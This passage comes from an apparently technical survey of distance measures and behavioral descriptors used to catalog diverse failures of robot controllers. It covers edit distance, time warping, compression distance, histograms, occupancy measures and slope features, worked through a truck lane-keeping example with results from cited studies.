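The index i runs over the sensors and motors, and the bracket is 1 if the two symbols differ and 0 if they match. Every robot has sensors and motors, so a programmer can use this distance without knowing anything about the task.

Suppose the truck's code is 1 at each step where it violates the rule and 0 at every other step. A and B then differ at four steps, and B and F at two, so B is again closer to F, the sudden exit, than to A. D and F get the same code because both violate the rule only at steps 9 and 10. Adding a third symbol for offsets of 2 and 3 would make them differ at four steps. Recording the steering as left, straight or right would probably not help, because the 0.14-degree steering error in the earlier drift calculation would not show up.

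### Edit distance

A short delay can make two action sequences look completely different under Hamming distance. One agent might alternate between left and right starting with left (L R L R L R), while another starts with right (R L R L R L). Their Hamming distance is 6, the maximum, even though deleting the first L and adding one at the end turns the first sequence into the second.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, which is 2 here. A program finds it by filling in a table. The entry G(i, j) is the distance between the first i symbols of x and the first j symbols of y:

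G(i, j) = min{ G(i−1, j) + 1, G(i, j−1) + 1, G(i−1, j−1) + r }

The value of r is 0 if the symbols x_i and y_j are the same and 1 if they differ. The table starts from G(i, 0) = i and G(0, j) = j.

Trujillo, Olague and colleagues (2011), in *Speciation in Behavioral Space for Evolutionary Robotics*, used edit distance to divide an evolving population of robot controllers into species, groups whose members behave alike. They split a one-meter-square arena into 16 cells and added a symbol to the robot's path each time it entered a new cell, so the path omits waiting times, like the route code described earlier. They recorded nothing during the first 500 time steps because the robots' shared starting place would have made them look similar. This omission would not suit a tester, because a start-up fault like A's could fall entirely within the unrecorded steps.

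Long paths leave room for more edits than short ones, so Trujillo and colleagues normalized the distance by the lengths |x| and |y|:

N(x, y) = 2·G(x, y) / (|x| + |y| + G(x, y))

(Their text gives replacements a weight of 0. This is presumably a misprint, since any two paths of equal length would then be at distance 0.)

They also tried two other measures. One compares the sets of unbroken stretches in each path. The other finds the longest common subsequence and subtracts the ratio of its length to |x| from 1. This subsequence is the longest list of symbols that appears in both paths in the same order, with or without gaps.

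To check the species, one observer compared the best controllers on five traits, such as driving direction and how sharply the robot turned at obstacles, and a second observer confirmed the ratings. The table gives averages per run for an arena with one obstacle. In the last row, controllers are grouped into species by the structure of their neural networks instead of by their paths.

| Measure | Controllers kept | Distinct behaviors | Ratio |
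|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 6.33 | 3.33 | 0.52 |
| Shared stretches | 5.33 | 3.33 | 0.62 |
| Common subsequence | 4.33 | 3.66 | 0.84 |
| Network structure | 5.00 | 1.90 | 0.38 |

All three path measures found significantly more distinct behaviors than network structure did, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The ratio measures how free the collection is of duplicates, but a tester cares more about whether anything is missing. In another task, where the robot had to return to a charging area, the common-subsequence measure kept two distinct controllers in every run. Network structure kept 10.4 on average, with 2.6 distinct behaviors among them. With five runs per method, the difference could be due to chance. Still, a tester might prefer ten reports that sometimes contain a third failure to two reports that never do.

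If we add a symbol to the truck's record only when the offset changes, A, B and C all become 0 4 0, F becomes 0 4, and D becomes 0 1 2 3 4. The normalized edit distance is 0.33 between A and F and 0.6 between D and F. Trujillo and colleagues put two controllers in the same species if this distance was below 0.4. At that threshold, F would join A, B and C.

The common-subsequence measure does worse on the drift. E passes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, with other values in between, so D is a subsequence of E and the distance from D to E is 0. The distance from E to D is 0.5, because the formula divides by the length of the first path only. Recording a symbol at every step would restore the timing, but B would then again be closer in edit distance to F (2) than to A (4).

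### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition, where it matches words spoken at different speeds. It works directly on numbers and lets one step of a rollout match several consecutive steps of another. It pairs the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other, never skips a step or goes backward, and looks for the pairing with the smallest total difference. The calculation fills a table much like the one for edit distance:

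W(i, j) = |x_i − y_j| + min{ W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1) }

The first entry is |x₁ − y₁|, and the minimum covers only entries that exist.

Under warping, A, B and C are all at distance 0 from one another, because they differ only in when the excursion happens and how long it lasts, and warping ignores both. A's two steps at an offset of 4 can match all eight of C's, and the zeros before and after them can be matched in the same way.

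A warping window limits the stretching by allowing step i to match step j only if |i − j| ≤ w. The distances change as the window widens:

| Window w | A to B | A to C, and B to C | B to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lockstep) | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A window of one or two steps seems a good compromise for A, B and C. It keeps them well apart, and the distance between A and a copy of A delayed by one step falls from 8 to 0. However, it also halves the distance between B and F. After a shift of one step, these two differ only in the last reading, where B is back at 0 and F is still at 4, and no window increases that reading's contribution to the distance.

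Warping without a window also produces inconsistent distances. F is at distance 4 from B but 16 from A, although the distance between A and B is 0. The novelty of F therefore depends on whether the archive contains A or B.

The distance between D and F is at least 8 with any window, because F jumps from 0 to 4 and has no values to match D's ones, twos and threes. This separation depends on infrequent readings. A real truck cannot jump sideways, so with more frequent readings F would also pass through 1, 2 and 3. The slow drift and the sudden exit would then be at distance 0, because they would visit the same offsets in the same order and differ only in speed.

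Warping also takes a lot of computation when rollouts are long. For two rollouts of 3,000 steps, the table has nine million entries, and novelty search computes a table for every comparison with the archive. A window of 30 steps cuts each table to about 180,000 entries.

### Compression distance

A compression program saves space by storing repeated material once. If it can store two rollouts together in little more space than one of them needs alone, they must have a lot in common. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, describe a distance based on this idea, the normalized compression distance. With C(x) for the compressed length of x and xy for the two rollouts joined end to end, it is

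NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

If two rollouts compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,200 bytes together, the distance is 0.2. If they compress to 2,000 bytes together, the distance is 1, because compressing them together saves no space.

In *Sustaining diversity using behavioral information distance*, Gomez (2009) applied this measure to the trajectories of evolving policies. On Tartarus, a test problem in which the agent can observe only part of its situation, the measure led to fitter and more general solutions than four measures that compared the policies' genes or structure.

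Kelly and Heywood (2014), in *Genotypic versus Behavioural Diversity for Teams of Programs*, used it for a simulated soccer exercise in which four players try to keep the ball from three opponents. At each step, they recorded the chosen action and 19 state variables, each reduced to low, medium or high. They joined the records of up to 100 games for each candidate and compared candidates by compression distance. Each candidate's score during the first of two stages of evolution was

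score = (1 − p) · fitness + p · novelty

with p = 0.4. The resulting players kept the ball significantly longer than players evolved with genetic diversity or with no diversity measure. The statistical test pooled 10,000 games from ten evolutionary runs per method, though, and games played by the same evolved players are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests.

A compressor can find a repeated stretch wherever it occurs, so this distance would probably treat an early slip and a late one as similar. Very long rollouts are a problem for the common program gzip, which searches for repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes. At 20 bytes per step, enough for the soccer players' 19 variables and one action, this covers about 1,640 steps. When gzip compresses two joined copies of a longer rollout, it can't reach back to the matching part of the first copy, so two identical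 rollouts can look unrelated.

### Generic and task-specific distances

Hamming and compression distances can use the raw readings of any agent, while a maze robot's endpoint is useful only because someone knows that the task is to reach a place. Researchers disagree about whether such task knowledge is necessary. Their experiments mostly test which kind of distance helps evolution find a good controller.

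*Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2010) compares several generic measures based only on sensor and motor values. A simulated robot had to find a ball, carry it to a basket, drop it in and go back for another. The search optimized both the number of balls collected and the diversity of behavior, and it evolved controllers that performed the whole sequence repeatedly. Doncieux and Mouret also asked people to judge which behaviors were similar. The measures grouped behaviors roughly as people did, but the measures closest to human judgment did not clearly make the search more efficient.

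*Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2012) compares the main published approaches more broadly, using three tasks and two genotypes (the encodings that evolution modifies to produce a controller). Encouraging diverse behavior substantially improved the search in all settings. Treating diversity as a separate objective worked best, and the generic Hamming distance was at least as efficient as the task-specific distances.

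This is good evidence that a designer can evolve a controller without first working out which behaviors matter. Like the maze results, it is much weaker evidence for failure search, because the benchmark measures progress on a task. Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, distinguish methods that help the search process from methods that change what counts as a good solution. The benchmark tests how well distances help the search, but a catalog of failures, which is meant to contain different failures, also needs them to help define what counts as a good solution. An engineer would want the catalog to match human judgment, and the 2010 comparison gives no reason to expect that the most efficient distance will match it best.

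Evolution also compares more varied candidates. It runs many controllers, some of which may spin in place while others drive straight, so their readings differ throughout the run. Failures of a single trained agent may be nearly identical except for a brief excursion. The humanoid in *DreamTest* produces 47 joint readings per step, or 14,100 in 300 steps. If each reading is either low or high and small disturbances change 2% of them, two otherwise identical runs differ in 282 readings, while a two-step excursion can change at most 94. Hamming distance would then reflect the disturbances more than the failure, unless the tester used knowledge of the task to choose which readings to count.

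Researchers can also combine distances instead of choosing one. Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, tested five distances on the ball-collecting task and on a six-legged walking robot. Using several distances in one run improved performance, and switching between them at random worked better than averaging them and took less computation. Morel and colleagues' grasping search switches between descriptors in a similar way. A tester who switches should keep all the failures found so far, because two failures that are far apart under a lockstep distance may look like duplicates under a warping distance.

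### Rollouts of unequal length

When a simulator stops at the first violation, the truck's records shrink to two steps for A and C, four for E, eight for B, and nine for D and F. Lockstep and Hamming distance are undefined for steps that only one record has, so the tester has to pad the shorter record or rescale both.

Padding fills the steps after a rollout ends with made-up data. Adding zeros to A's record suggests that the truck returned to the center at once, and repeating the last value suggests that it never returned. With repeated values, A is 24 from B but only 4 from E, mostly because A and E both failed early. The effect grows with the length of the test. If one rollout stops at step 100 and another continues to step 3,000, about 97% of the comparison is between real data and padding. A special symbol for "finished" avoids a made-up offset, but the distance then mostly measures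 how much longer one rollout lasted.

Rescaling stretches or shrinks every record to the same number of points. It needs no padding but removes duration, so a two-second drift can get the same descriptor as a twenty-minute one. This makes rescaling a poor choice for detecting slow drift.

Edit distance accepts sequences of any length, but it can't be smaller than the difference between the lengths. A path of 5 cells is at least 95 edits from a path of 100, even if the longer path contains the shorter one. The normalized distance is still at least 0.95.

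Warping also accepts records of unequal length. But once the simulator cuts the records short, A, B, C and F each consist of some zeros followed by a single 4. Warping without a window then puts all four at distance 0 from each other, and only the drift and the erratic run remain distinct.

Compression distance, like edit distance, tends to be large when two rollouts differ greatly in length. If one rollout compresses to 100 bytes and another to 1,000, their distance is at least about 0.9, even if the first is an exact excerpt from the second. Kelly and Heywood's players earned fitness by making the game last longer, so good players produced longer records. The distance between a good and a bad candidate therefore probably reflected their scores as well as their styles of play.

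### From distances to a grid

Novelty search can use any of these distances directly, but the MAP-Elites grid needs coordinates for each rollout, and a distance gives only one number for each pair of rollouts. Using the steps of the path as coordinates would make the grid too large, because even ten steps with five possible offsets each give 5¹⁰ cells, almost ten million.

One solution is to drop the grid and have the archive accept any rollout that is farther than some threshold from everything stored. Any other rollout competes with its nearest neighbor. Suppose the threshold is a lockstep distance of 10 and the trucks arrive in the same order as in the earlier MAP-Elites example, D, A, C, B, E, F. The first five all enter. F is only 8 from B and has the same number of steps in violation, so it does not replace B, and the tester loses the sudden exit. The archive still keeps five rollouts,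 which is far better than the single failure that survived when the descriptor was the maximum offset.

Alternatively, the tester can choose a few reference rollouts and use the distances to them as coordinates. A faultless run seems a natural reference, but the lockstep distance to it is just the sum of the offsets. That sum is 8 for A, B and F, 20 for D and E, and 32 for C, whatever order the offsets come in. Using A and F as references separates all six rollouts:

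| Rollout | Distance to A | Distance to F |
|---|---|---|
| A, early slip | 0 | 16 |
| B, late slip with recovery | 16 | 8 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 24 | 32 |
| D, slow drift | 26 | 12 |
| E, erratic | 20 | 16 |
| F, sudden exit | 16 | 0 |

Before drawing this map, the tester must have already found an early slip and a sudden exit to use as references. A new kind of failure could also happen to be the same distance from each reference as an old one. Path signatures and autoencoders don't need references because they compute coordinates from the path itself.

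## Averages, histograms and other state-visitation statistics

Visitation statistics measure how much time an agent spends in each kind of state, but not the order in which it visits them. They can be computed from each rollout alone, so a tester can use them as coordinates in a MAP-Elites grid without choosing reference rollouts. They also have the same length whether a rollout lasts ten steps or ten thousand. Losing the order matters when distinguishing failures such as A and B, which differ only in timing.

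### Averages over a whole rollout

The simplest statistic is the average of one quantity over all steps. The truck's average offset is 0.8 decimeters in A, B and F, 2.0 in D and E, and 3.2 in C. The average separates the slow drift in D from the sudden exit in F. With more frequent readings, a warping distance could no longer separate them, but the average still would, because D spends most of the run at offsets between 1 and 3, while F would pass through them in a moment.

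An average can also make a failure look like a normal run. A truck that drives 1 decimeter off center for eight of its ten steps has the same average offset as A, 0.8 decimeters, but unlike A it never leaves its lane. Brief failures barely change the average of a long rollout. A two-step slip to 4 decimeters raises the average offset of a 3,000-step rollout by less than 0.003 decimeters.

For walking robots, researchers often record the share of time each foot touches the ground. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* gives foot contact as its example of a descriptor, and *AutoQD* uses these shares as the hand-made descriptors in five of its six test tasks. A two-legged robot that hops on its left leg might score (0.5, 0), which distinguishes it from one that uses both legs. However, a robot that runs and one that jumps with both feet together can each score (0.5, 0.5), because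 the shares don't show whether the feet land at the same time. They can also fail to reveal a fall. If the runner falls and lies on its back for the last 100 of 1,000 time steps, its score drops to (0.45, 0.45), but a healthy robot with a slightly bouncier stride could get the same score.

### Which quantities to average

Adding more averages to a descriptor can weaken the search, even though it may separate more behaviors. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, evolved controllers for five simulated robots that share a charging station. The station holds one robot at a time, and a robot that runs out of energy dies. Their short descriptor contains the share of robots alive at the end and the average energy of the living robots. A longer one adds the robots' average speed and their average distance from the station. Over 30 runs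 with each descriptor, novelty search reached significantly lower fitness with the longer one.

Gomes and colleagues explain that the search could keep finding new combinations of speed and distance without keeping any robots alive. In almost all the regions it explored, at most one robot survived. Rewarding fitness as well as novelty raised the longer descriptor's scores in this charging task. In another task, where seven robots had to gather in one place, using a longer descriptor did no harm. It combined 50 readings of the robots' average distance from the swarm's center with 50 readings of the number of clusters. These quantities depend on each other because robots close to the center cannot form many separate clusters. The cluster readings therefore added few new combinations to explore.

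Speed can still be a useful feature despite this result. Suppose one swarm never moves, while another drives around at full speed and never finds the station. Both end with no survivors, and both average roughly half of a full charge because their energy falls steadily from full to empty. The short descriptor, which ignores speed, therefore merges two failures with different causes that average speed would separate. One successful behavior, waiting almost motionless near the station to save energy, also appeared less often with the short descriptor.

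Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, leave the choice of quantities to a program. The experimenter writes a formal description of the task, listing groups of objects (such as robots, a gate and the walls), the attributes of each object that can change, and a function for the distance between any two objects. At each step, the program calculates

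- the size of each group,
- the average attributes of its members,
- the average distance between members of the same group, and
- the average distance between each pair of groups.

At the end of the run, the program keeps the average and final value of every feature and adds the run's duration. Ten features give a descriptor of 21 numbers, and 13 give 27. The program then rescales each number by its mean and standard deviation in the current population, so that a feature with large units does not dominate the distance. In one version, it also multiplies each number by a weight equal to 0.25 plus the mutual information between the feature and fitness. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

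The three test tasks were the charging task, a pursuit of a fleeing robot, and an escape through a gate that closes soon after the first robot passes. In 20 runs per method, novelty search with any of the descriptors did better than a search for fitness alone. Hand-made descriptors scored slightly higher than the weighted features in the charging and gate tasks, but the best controllers from both looked much the same. The weights made a significant difference only in the charging task.

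Without weights, the search explored behaviors more evenly, and in the charging task it reached a region that the other methods had mostly neglected. A tester might therefore do better without weights. Weights favor features that predict fitness, but a feature can indicate the cause of a failure without predicting its severity.

This recipe gives an average, a final value and a duration for the truck's offset. These values divide the runs into the groups {A, B}, {C}, {D, E} and {F}. The final value separates the sudden exit from the two brief slips, but the slow drift and the erratic run still have the same descriptor.

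### Histograms and state counts

A histogram divides the possible states into cells and records the share of steps spent in each. With one cell per decimeter of offset, A, B and F all give (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.2), C gives (0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0.8), and D and E give 0.2 in every cell. The truck that drove 1 decimeter off center now has a different descriptor from A, since it never enters the last cell. But the six failures still form the same groups as with the plain average: {A, B, F}, {D, E} and {C}. Finer cells would not split these groups, because the rollouts in each group contain exactly the same values.

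The number of cells in a histogram grows quickly with the number of quantities it covers. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (Gomes and Christensen, 2013) uses a histogram over everything the robots sense and do, called the combined state count. In its version of the charging task, each robot has 14 sensor values. Reducing each value to low, medium or high gives 3¹⁴ possible combinations, almost 4.8 million, before counting the motors.

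Their program stores only the combinations that occur. At every step, it reads each robot's sensors and motors, reduces each value to one of three levels, and adds one divided by the number of robots to the count for that combination. It does not record which robot was in which state. After the run, it deletes every combination that makes up 1% or less of the total. This saves a lot of memory, because in preliminary tests the robots spent 99% of their time in 10% of the states they visited.

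The deletion could remove the violations a tester is looking for. In a 3,000-step rollout of a single agent, it would erase any state that lasted 30 steps or fewer, and many violations are shorter than that. A tester who needs to save memory would do better to delete rare states only when they satisfy the requirement.

To compare two swarms, Gomes and Christensen add up the absolute differences between their counts and divide by the sum of all the counts. This measure, the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity, is 0 for identical counts and 1 when the swarms have no state in common. For the truck, any two of the groups {A, B, F}, {C} and {D, E} are 0.6 apart. The measure treats an offset of 3 as no closer to 4 than to 0, so it doesn't place the drift between the brief slips and the long excursion, even though the drift's offsets are in between.

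This probably contributed to the poor results of the combined state count, which was the least effective generic measure in both of Gomes and Christensen's tasks. They found that evolved swarms visited more and more states as the search went on, but the number of states they shared with other swarms did not grow correspondingly. When two swarms share no states, their distance is always 1, however similar the states are. Gomes and Christensen suggest including the similarity between states in the distance.

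### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure extends the histogram to actions and to many runs of one policy. For each state s and action a, it adds up the probability of finding the agent in s and choosing a at each step, with smaller weights for later steps:

o(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γᵗ · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The sum starts at t = 0. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1 over an infinite rollout.

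*AutoQD* builds on a known result that this measure determines a policy completely under standard assumptions. The agent must observe the full state and choose its action from the current state alone, which makes its policy Markovian. The probability of choosing a in a state s that the agent visits is then

π(a | s) = o(s, a) / Σ_a′ o(s, a′)

where the lower sum covers all actions a′. If an agent spends 6% of its discounted time in a certain state while steering left and 2% in the same state while steering right, it steers left there with a probability of 0.75. An agent with a memory can act differently each time it comes to the same state, so its occupancy measure does not determine how it chooses.

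This result is very useful for comparing policies, but less useful for comparing the failures of one policy. The six trucks all run the same controller, which the tester already has. The tester needs a description of each run, but the measure adds all visits to a state into one number without recording what came before or after. Someone with the full measure, the starting state and an exact simulator could recover the policy and rerun it to see the order of events. However, computing the distance between two measures doesn't involve this reconstruction, and a histogram of offsets contains too little information about the state to recover the policy.

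### How *AutoQD* turns occupancy into a descriptor

For a robot with dozens of continuous state variables, a table of o(s, a) would be far too large to store. *AutoQD* replaces it with 100 numbers and then reduces these to four. It begins by joining the state and action at each step into one vector x and computing D = 100 random Fourier features:

φ_i(x) = √(2/D) · cos(w_i · x + c_i)

The program draws the vectors w_i from a normal distribution and the shifts c_i uniformly between 0 and 2π, then keeps them fixed. Each feature is a wave in a random direction through the space of states and actions.

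Next, it takes the discounted average of these features over each rollout, and then the plain average over n rollouts of the policy:

ψ = (1/n) · Σ_j (1 − γ) · Σ_t γᵗ · φ(x_t,j)

The index j runs over the rollouts, and the main experiments used five per policy. Averaging waves preserves much more information than averaging the states themselves. For example, a truck that stays at an offset of 2 has the same average offset as one that spends half its time at 0 and half at 4, but most waves have different averages for the two trucks.

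The distance between two of these vectors approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If X and X′ are independent draws from one occupancy measure and Y and Y′ from the other, its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 · E[k(X, Y)]

Here E is the average over draws, and k is the similarity of two points, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²). With this k, the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical. The width σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. *AutoQD* proves that large errors in the approximation become exponentially less likely as the numbers of rollouts and features grow.

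The similarity k does what Gomes and Christensen suggested for their state counts. With σ = 2 and no discounting, A and C are 0.79 apart and D is 0.48 from each, so the drift now lies between the brief slips and the long excursion. The distances within {A, B, F} and within {D, E} are still 0.

A grid over 100 numbers would be impossibly large, so the program's last step is to project them onto four directions. It finds the directions in which the stored policies differ most by principal component analysis, giving more weight to policies with higher returns. It then rescales each direction so that the middle 90% of the policies fall between −1 and 1, and divides it into ten intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. The program recalculates the projection after 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 of the search's 500 iterations.

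In failure search, the projection could drop the direction that distinguishes a rare kind of failure, because the program keeps only four directions and a rare failure adds little to the overall variation. Weighting by severity instead of return would help only if the rare failure were also severe.

### Scores against hand-made descriptors

*AutoQD* compares its descriptors with hand-made ones on six simulated robots, using the same search algorithm and three random seeds. Each pair of scores below lists *AutoQD* first.

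| Task | Grid score, in units of 10⁴ | Vendi score | Vendi score weighted by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 / 182.6 | 72.4 / 39.5 | 60.2 / 39.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 / 24.9 | 5.3 / 3.4 | 1.4 / 2.1 |
| Hopper | 1.8 / 1.2 | 4.5 / 2.9 | 1.9 / 1.4 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 / 11.1 | 16.9 / 4.7 | 6.0 / 3.2 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 / 11.4 | 8.4 / 10.2 | 7.2 / 9.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 / 1.8 | 12.2 / 1.6 | 5.2 / 0.8 |

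The grid score places the finished collection in a grid over the hand-made descriptors and adds up the returns. The Vendi score estimates how many different policies a collection contains, so a hundred copies of one policy would score 1. It measures similarity using a separate, larger set of random features, but these are much like the ones in *AutoQD*'s own descriptor, which may give *AutoQD* an advantage.

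*AutoQD* had a higher grid score than its competitor in all six tasks, even though the competitor searched the same grid used for scoring. Part of the reason may be that the search algorithm both methods shared was not good at filling that grid. In Walker2d, *AutoQD* filled 157 cells of the hand-made grid and the competitor filled 91, but a different algorithm, PGA-ME, filled 320 with the same hand-made descriptors. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of foot contact as a descriptor than it appears to be from the table.

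*AutoQD* scored below the hand-made descriptors on both Vendi scores in Walker2d and on the weighted score in HalfCheetah. An autoencoder baseline had the best Vendi scores in HalfCheetah. Some of these gaps are small given only three seeds. In Walker2d, for instance, *AutoQD*'s Vendi score is 1.8 below that of the hand-made descriptors, but its standard error is 3.2.

In HalfCheetah, many policies slid along close to the ground with small, rapid leg movements, which made them varied but slow. In Walker2d, the search found many variations in the movement of the lowest joints but neglected those that involve lifting the legs. *AutoQD* attributes both problems to early convergence. Sliding and foot movements are stable and easy to find, so they may have filled the archive first and determined the four directions of the projection. A failure search could have a similar problem if it found hundreds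 of variants of one common crash before anything else.

### Late failures and the discount

Discounting gives late failures less weight than early ones. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, step 500 has about 0.7% of the weight of step 0, and all steps from 500 onward have a combined weight of 0.66 times that of step 0. A truck that leaves its lane at step 500 and never returns would therefore appear to spend less time outside it than a truck that is outside only at step 0.

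*AutoQD* uses a much milder discount of 0.999. Step 500 keeps about 61% of the first step's weight and step 1,000 about 37%, but the last step of a 3,000-step rollout keeps only 5%. This favors the beginning of a run, unlike the curiosity method described earlier, which discounts it.

Because the weights change with time, a discounted histogram retains some information about order. With a discount of 0.9, A's two steps outside the lane have a total weight of 1.71 and B's have a total of 0.91, so the histogram distinguishes the two slips. But the weight depends on both timing and duration, and the histogram can't separate them. A truck that left its lane only at step 2 would have a weight of 0.90 outside the lane, nearly the same as B with its two steps near the end.

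When a rollout stops early, the formula for ψ leaves out the weight of the steps after the end. At a discount of 0.999, a rollout that stops at step 100 has only about 10% of the weight of an endless one, so its 100 features all shrink toward zero. If the simulator ends each run at the first violation, all early failures will have descriptors close together, whatever their causes. Giving every recorded step the same weight, 1/T, solves this problem and removes the bias against late failures, but the descriptor once again ignores the order of steps entirely.

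### Averages for separate parts of the rollout

A tester can restore some of the order of states by averaging each half of the rollout separately or by recording moves between cells. The table gives both for the truck.

| Rollout | Average, steps 1 to 5 | Average, steps 6 to 10 | Changes of cell | Steps that stay in the same cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early slip | 1.6 | 0 | 0→4, 4→0 | six at 0, one at 4 |
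| B, late slip with recovery | 0 | 1.6 | 0→4, 4→0 | six at 0, one at 4 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0→4, 4→0 | seven at 4 |
| D, slow drift | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0→1, 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 | one at each offset |
| E, erratic | 1.6 | 2.4 | nine, including 4→0 | none |
| F, sudden exit | 0 | 1.6 | 0→4 | seven at 0, one at 4 |

The half-run averages separate every pair except B and F. They add only one number per quantity. For a single quantity they fit easily in a grid, since ten intervals per average make 100 cells. But the humanoid in *DreamTest* has 47 joint readings, so it would need 94 averages.

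Splitting a long rollout into halves shows only roughly when something happened. In a 3,000-step rollout, the same slip falls in the first half whether it occurs at step 100 or step 1,400. Locating it to within 50 steps takes 60 windows, and so 60 numbers per quantity. As the windows shrink, the descriptor becomes a sampled path again, and two copies of the same slip in different windows look as different as they did under lockstep distance.

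Gomes and Christensen also varied the number of time windows in their other generic measure, the sampled average state. For each of W equal time windows, this measure averages every sensor and motor value over all the robots. The distance between two swarms is the sum of the absolute differences between their averages. They divided 250-second runs into 1, 10 or 50 windows and repeated evolution ten times for each setting. In the gathering task, the number of windows made no significant difference. In the charging task, scores tended to rise with the number of windows, and 50 windows did significantly better than one window or the combined state count.

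Gomes and Christensen suspect that the order of behavior matters more in the charging task than in the gathering task, because robots must find the charging station before they can share it but can gather by following one simple pattern throughout. They did not test this explanation. The descriptor is also large, since 14 sensor values over 50 windows make 700 numbers. Gomes and Christensen note that the measure does not apply when runs differ in length.

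### Counting transitions

Counting how often the agent moves from each cell to each other cell, or stays in place, also preserves some of the order. These counts separate F from B, because F never returns from 4 to 0. They also separate D from E, because E jumps between distant offsets while D rises one cell at a time. The only rollouts they can't separate are A and B, which contain the same moves at different times. The half-run averages can separate A and B because of that difference in timing, so a descriptor that combines both kinds of statistic distinguishes all six rollouts.

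Transition counts need many more dimensions than averages. With n cells there are n² possible transitions, so the truck's five cells give 25 counts, and a map with 100 cells would give 10,000. Dividing the range of each of the truck's 25 counts into ten intervals would already make a grid of 10²⁵ cells, so the tester would have to use an archive without a grid or project the counts to a few dimensions.

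Using only two cells, inside and outside the lane, reduces the 25 counts to four. The slow drift and the sudden exit then have the same counts, because both trucks leave the lane once, at step 9, and stay out. Dividing the lane into cells separates these failures, even with more frequent readings, because only the drifting truck stays in each cell for many steps.

Late recoveries are still hard to detect in long rollouts. Suppose two trucks leave their lanes near the start of a 3,000-step run, and one returns ten steps before the end. Its second-half average is 3.97, against 4 for the truck that never returns. Its transition counts include one return to the lane among 2,999 transitions, which has almost no effect on the distance between the two trucks' descriptors unless the tester gives rare transitions extra weight.

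## Time-series features: trend, timing and order

Time-series features preserve some of a rollout's order using far fewer numbers than narrow time windows. Each feature reduces a whole signal to one number, which usually changes if the same readings come in a different order. A tester who uses two or three of these features can still use a MAP-Elites grid.

### Slope and largest step

The fitted slope measures the trend of a signal. It belongs to the straight line that comes closest to the readings, in the sense of the smallest total squared error:

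slope = Σ_t (t − t̄)(x_t − x̄) / Σ_t (t − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the middle of the run, 5.5 for ten steps, and x̄ is the average reading. High readings late in the run raise the slope, high readings early lower it, and readings near the middle have little effect. The largest one-step change, the maximum of |x_{t+1} − x_t|, detects abrupt movement anywhere in the run.

| Rollout | Slope | Largest step | Slope cell |
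|---|---|---|---|
| A, early slip | −0.29 | 4 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| B, late slip with recovery | 0.29 | 4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C, long excursion with late recovery | 0 | 4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| D, slow drift | 0.48 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| E, erratic | 0.17 | 4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| F, sudden exit | 0.39 | 4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

These two numbers separate all six truck rollouts, even A and B, which whole-run averages and transition counts could not separate. A grid with slope cells 0.2 wide, starting at −0.4, loses some of this separation because it puts B in the same cell as F, and C in the same cell as E. Cells half as wide would separate all six, but delaying a two-step slip by one step changes its slope by almost 0.1, so the narrower cells would count the same slip as a new failure nearly every time it moved by one step.

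Even with exact values, quite different failures can look the same. A two-step slip at steps 5 and 6 has a slope of 0 and a largest step of 4, the same as C, because both are symmetric about the middle of the run. The average offset would distinguish them.

A brief failure barely changes the slope of a long rollout. A two-step slip to 4 decimeters changes the slope of a 3,000-step record by at most about 0.000005 decimeters per step, while a drift that covers the same 4 decimeters over the whole run has a slope of 0.0013. The largest step-to-step change reflects the full size of the slip regardless of the rollout's length, so the two features complement each other.

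### Drift against noise

The slope is particularly useful for detecting slow drift, which noise hides over a few steps of a realistic signal. Suppose the truck's offset grows by 0.004 decimeters per step, reaching the 4-decimeter limit after 1,000 steps, and each reading has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 decimeters. The drift in one step is then only 0.8% of the noise's standard deviation.

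The standard error of the slope, the typical size of its random error, is the noise divided by the spread of the time values. For n steps,

SE = 0.5 / √[(n³ − n) / 12]

The spread grows roughly as n to the power 1.5, so ten times as many steps make the drift about 32 times as clear.

| Steps in the fit | Drift over those steps | Slope in standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
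| 100 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 73 |

The drift is invisible at 10 steps, could still be chance at 100, and is unmistakable at 1,000. A tester who computes slopes only within short windows can therefore miss a drift that is clear from the slope of the whole run.

The figure of 73 depends on the noise being independent. That is unlikely here, because a truck slightly left of center will probably still be there a moment later. If neighboring noise values had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be more than four times as large, and the slope would be about 17 standard errors from zero. That is still conclusive, but the same correction would leave the result for 100 steps inconclusive.

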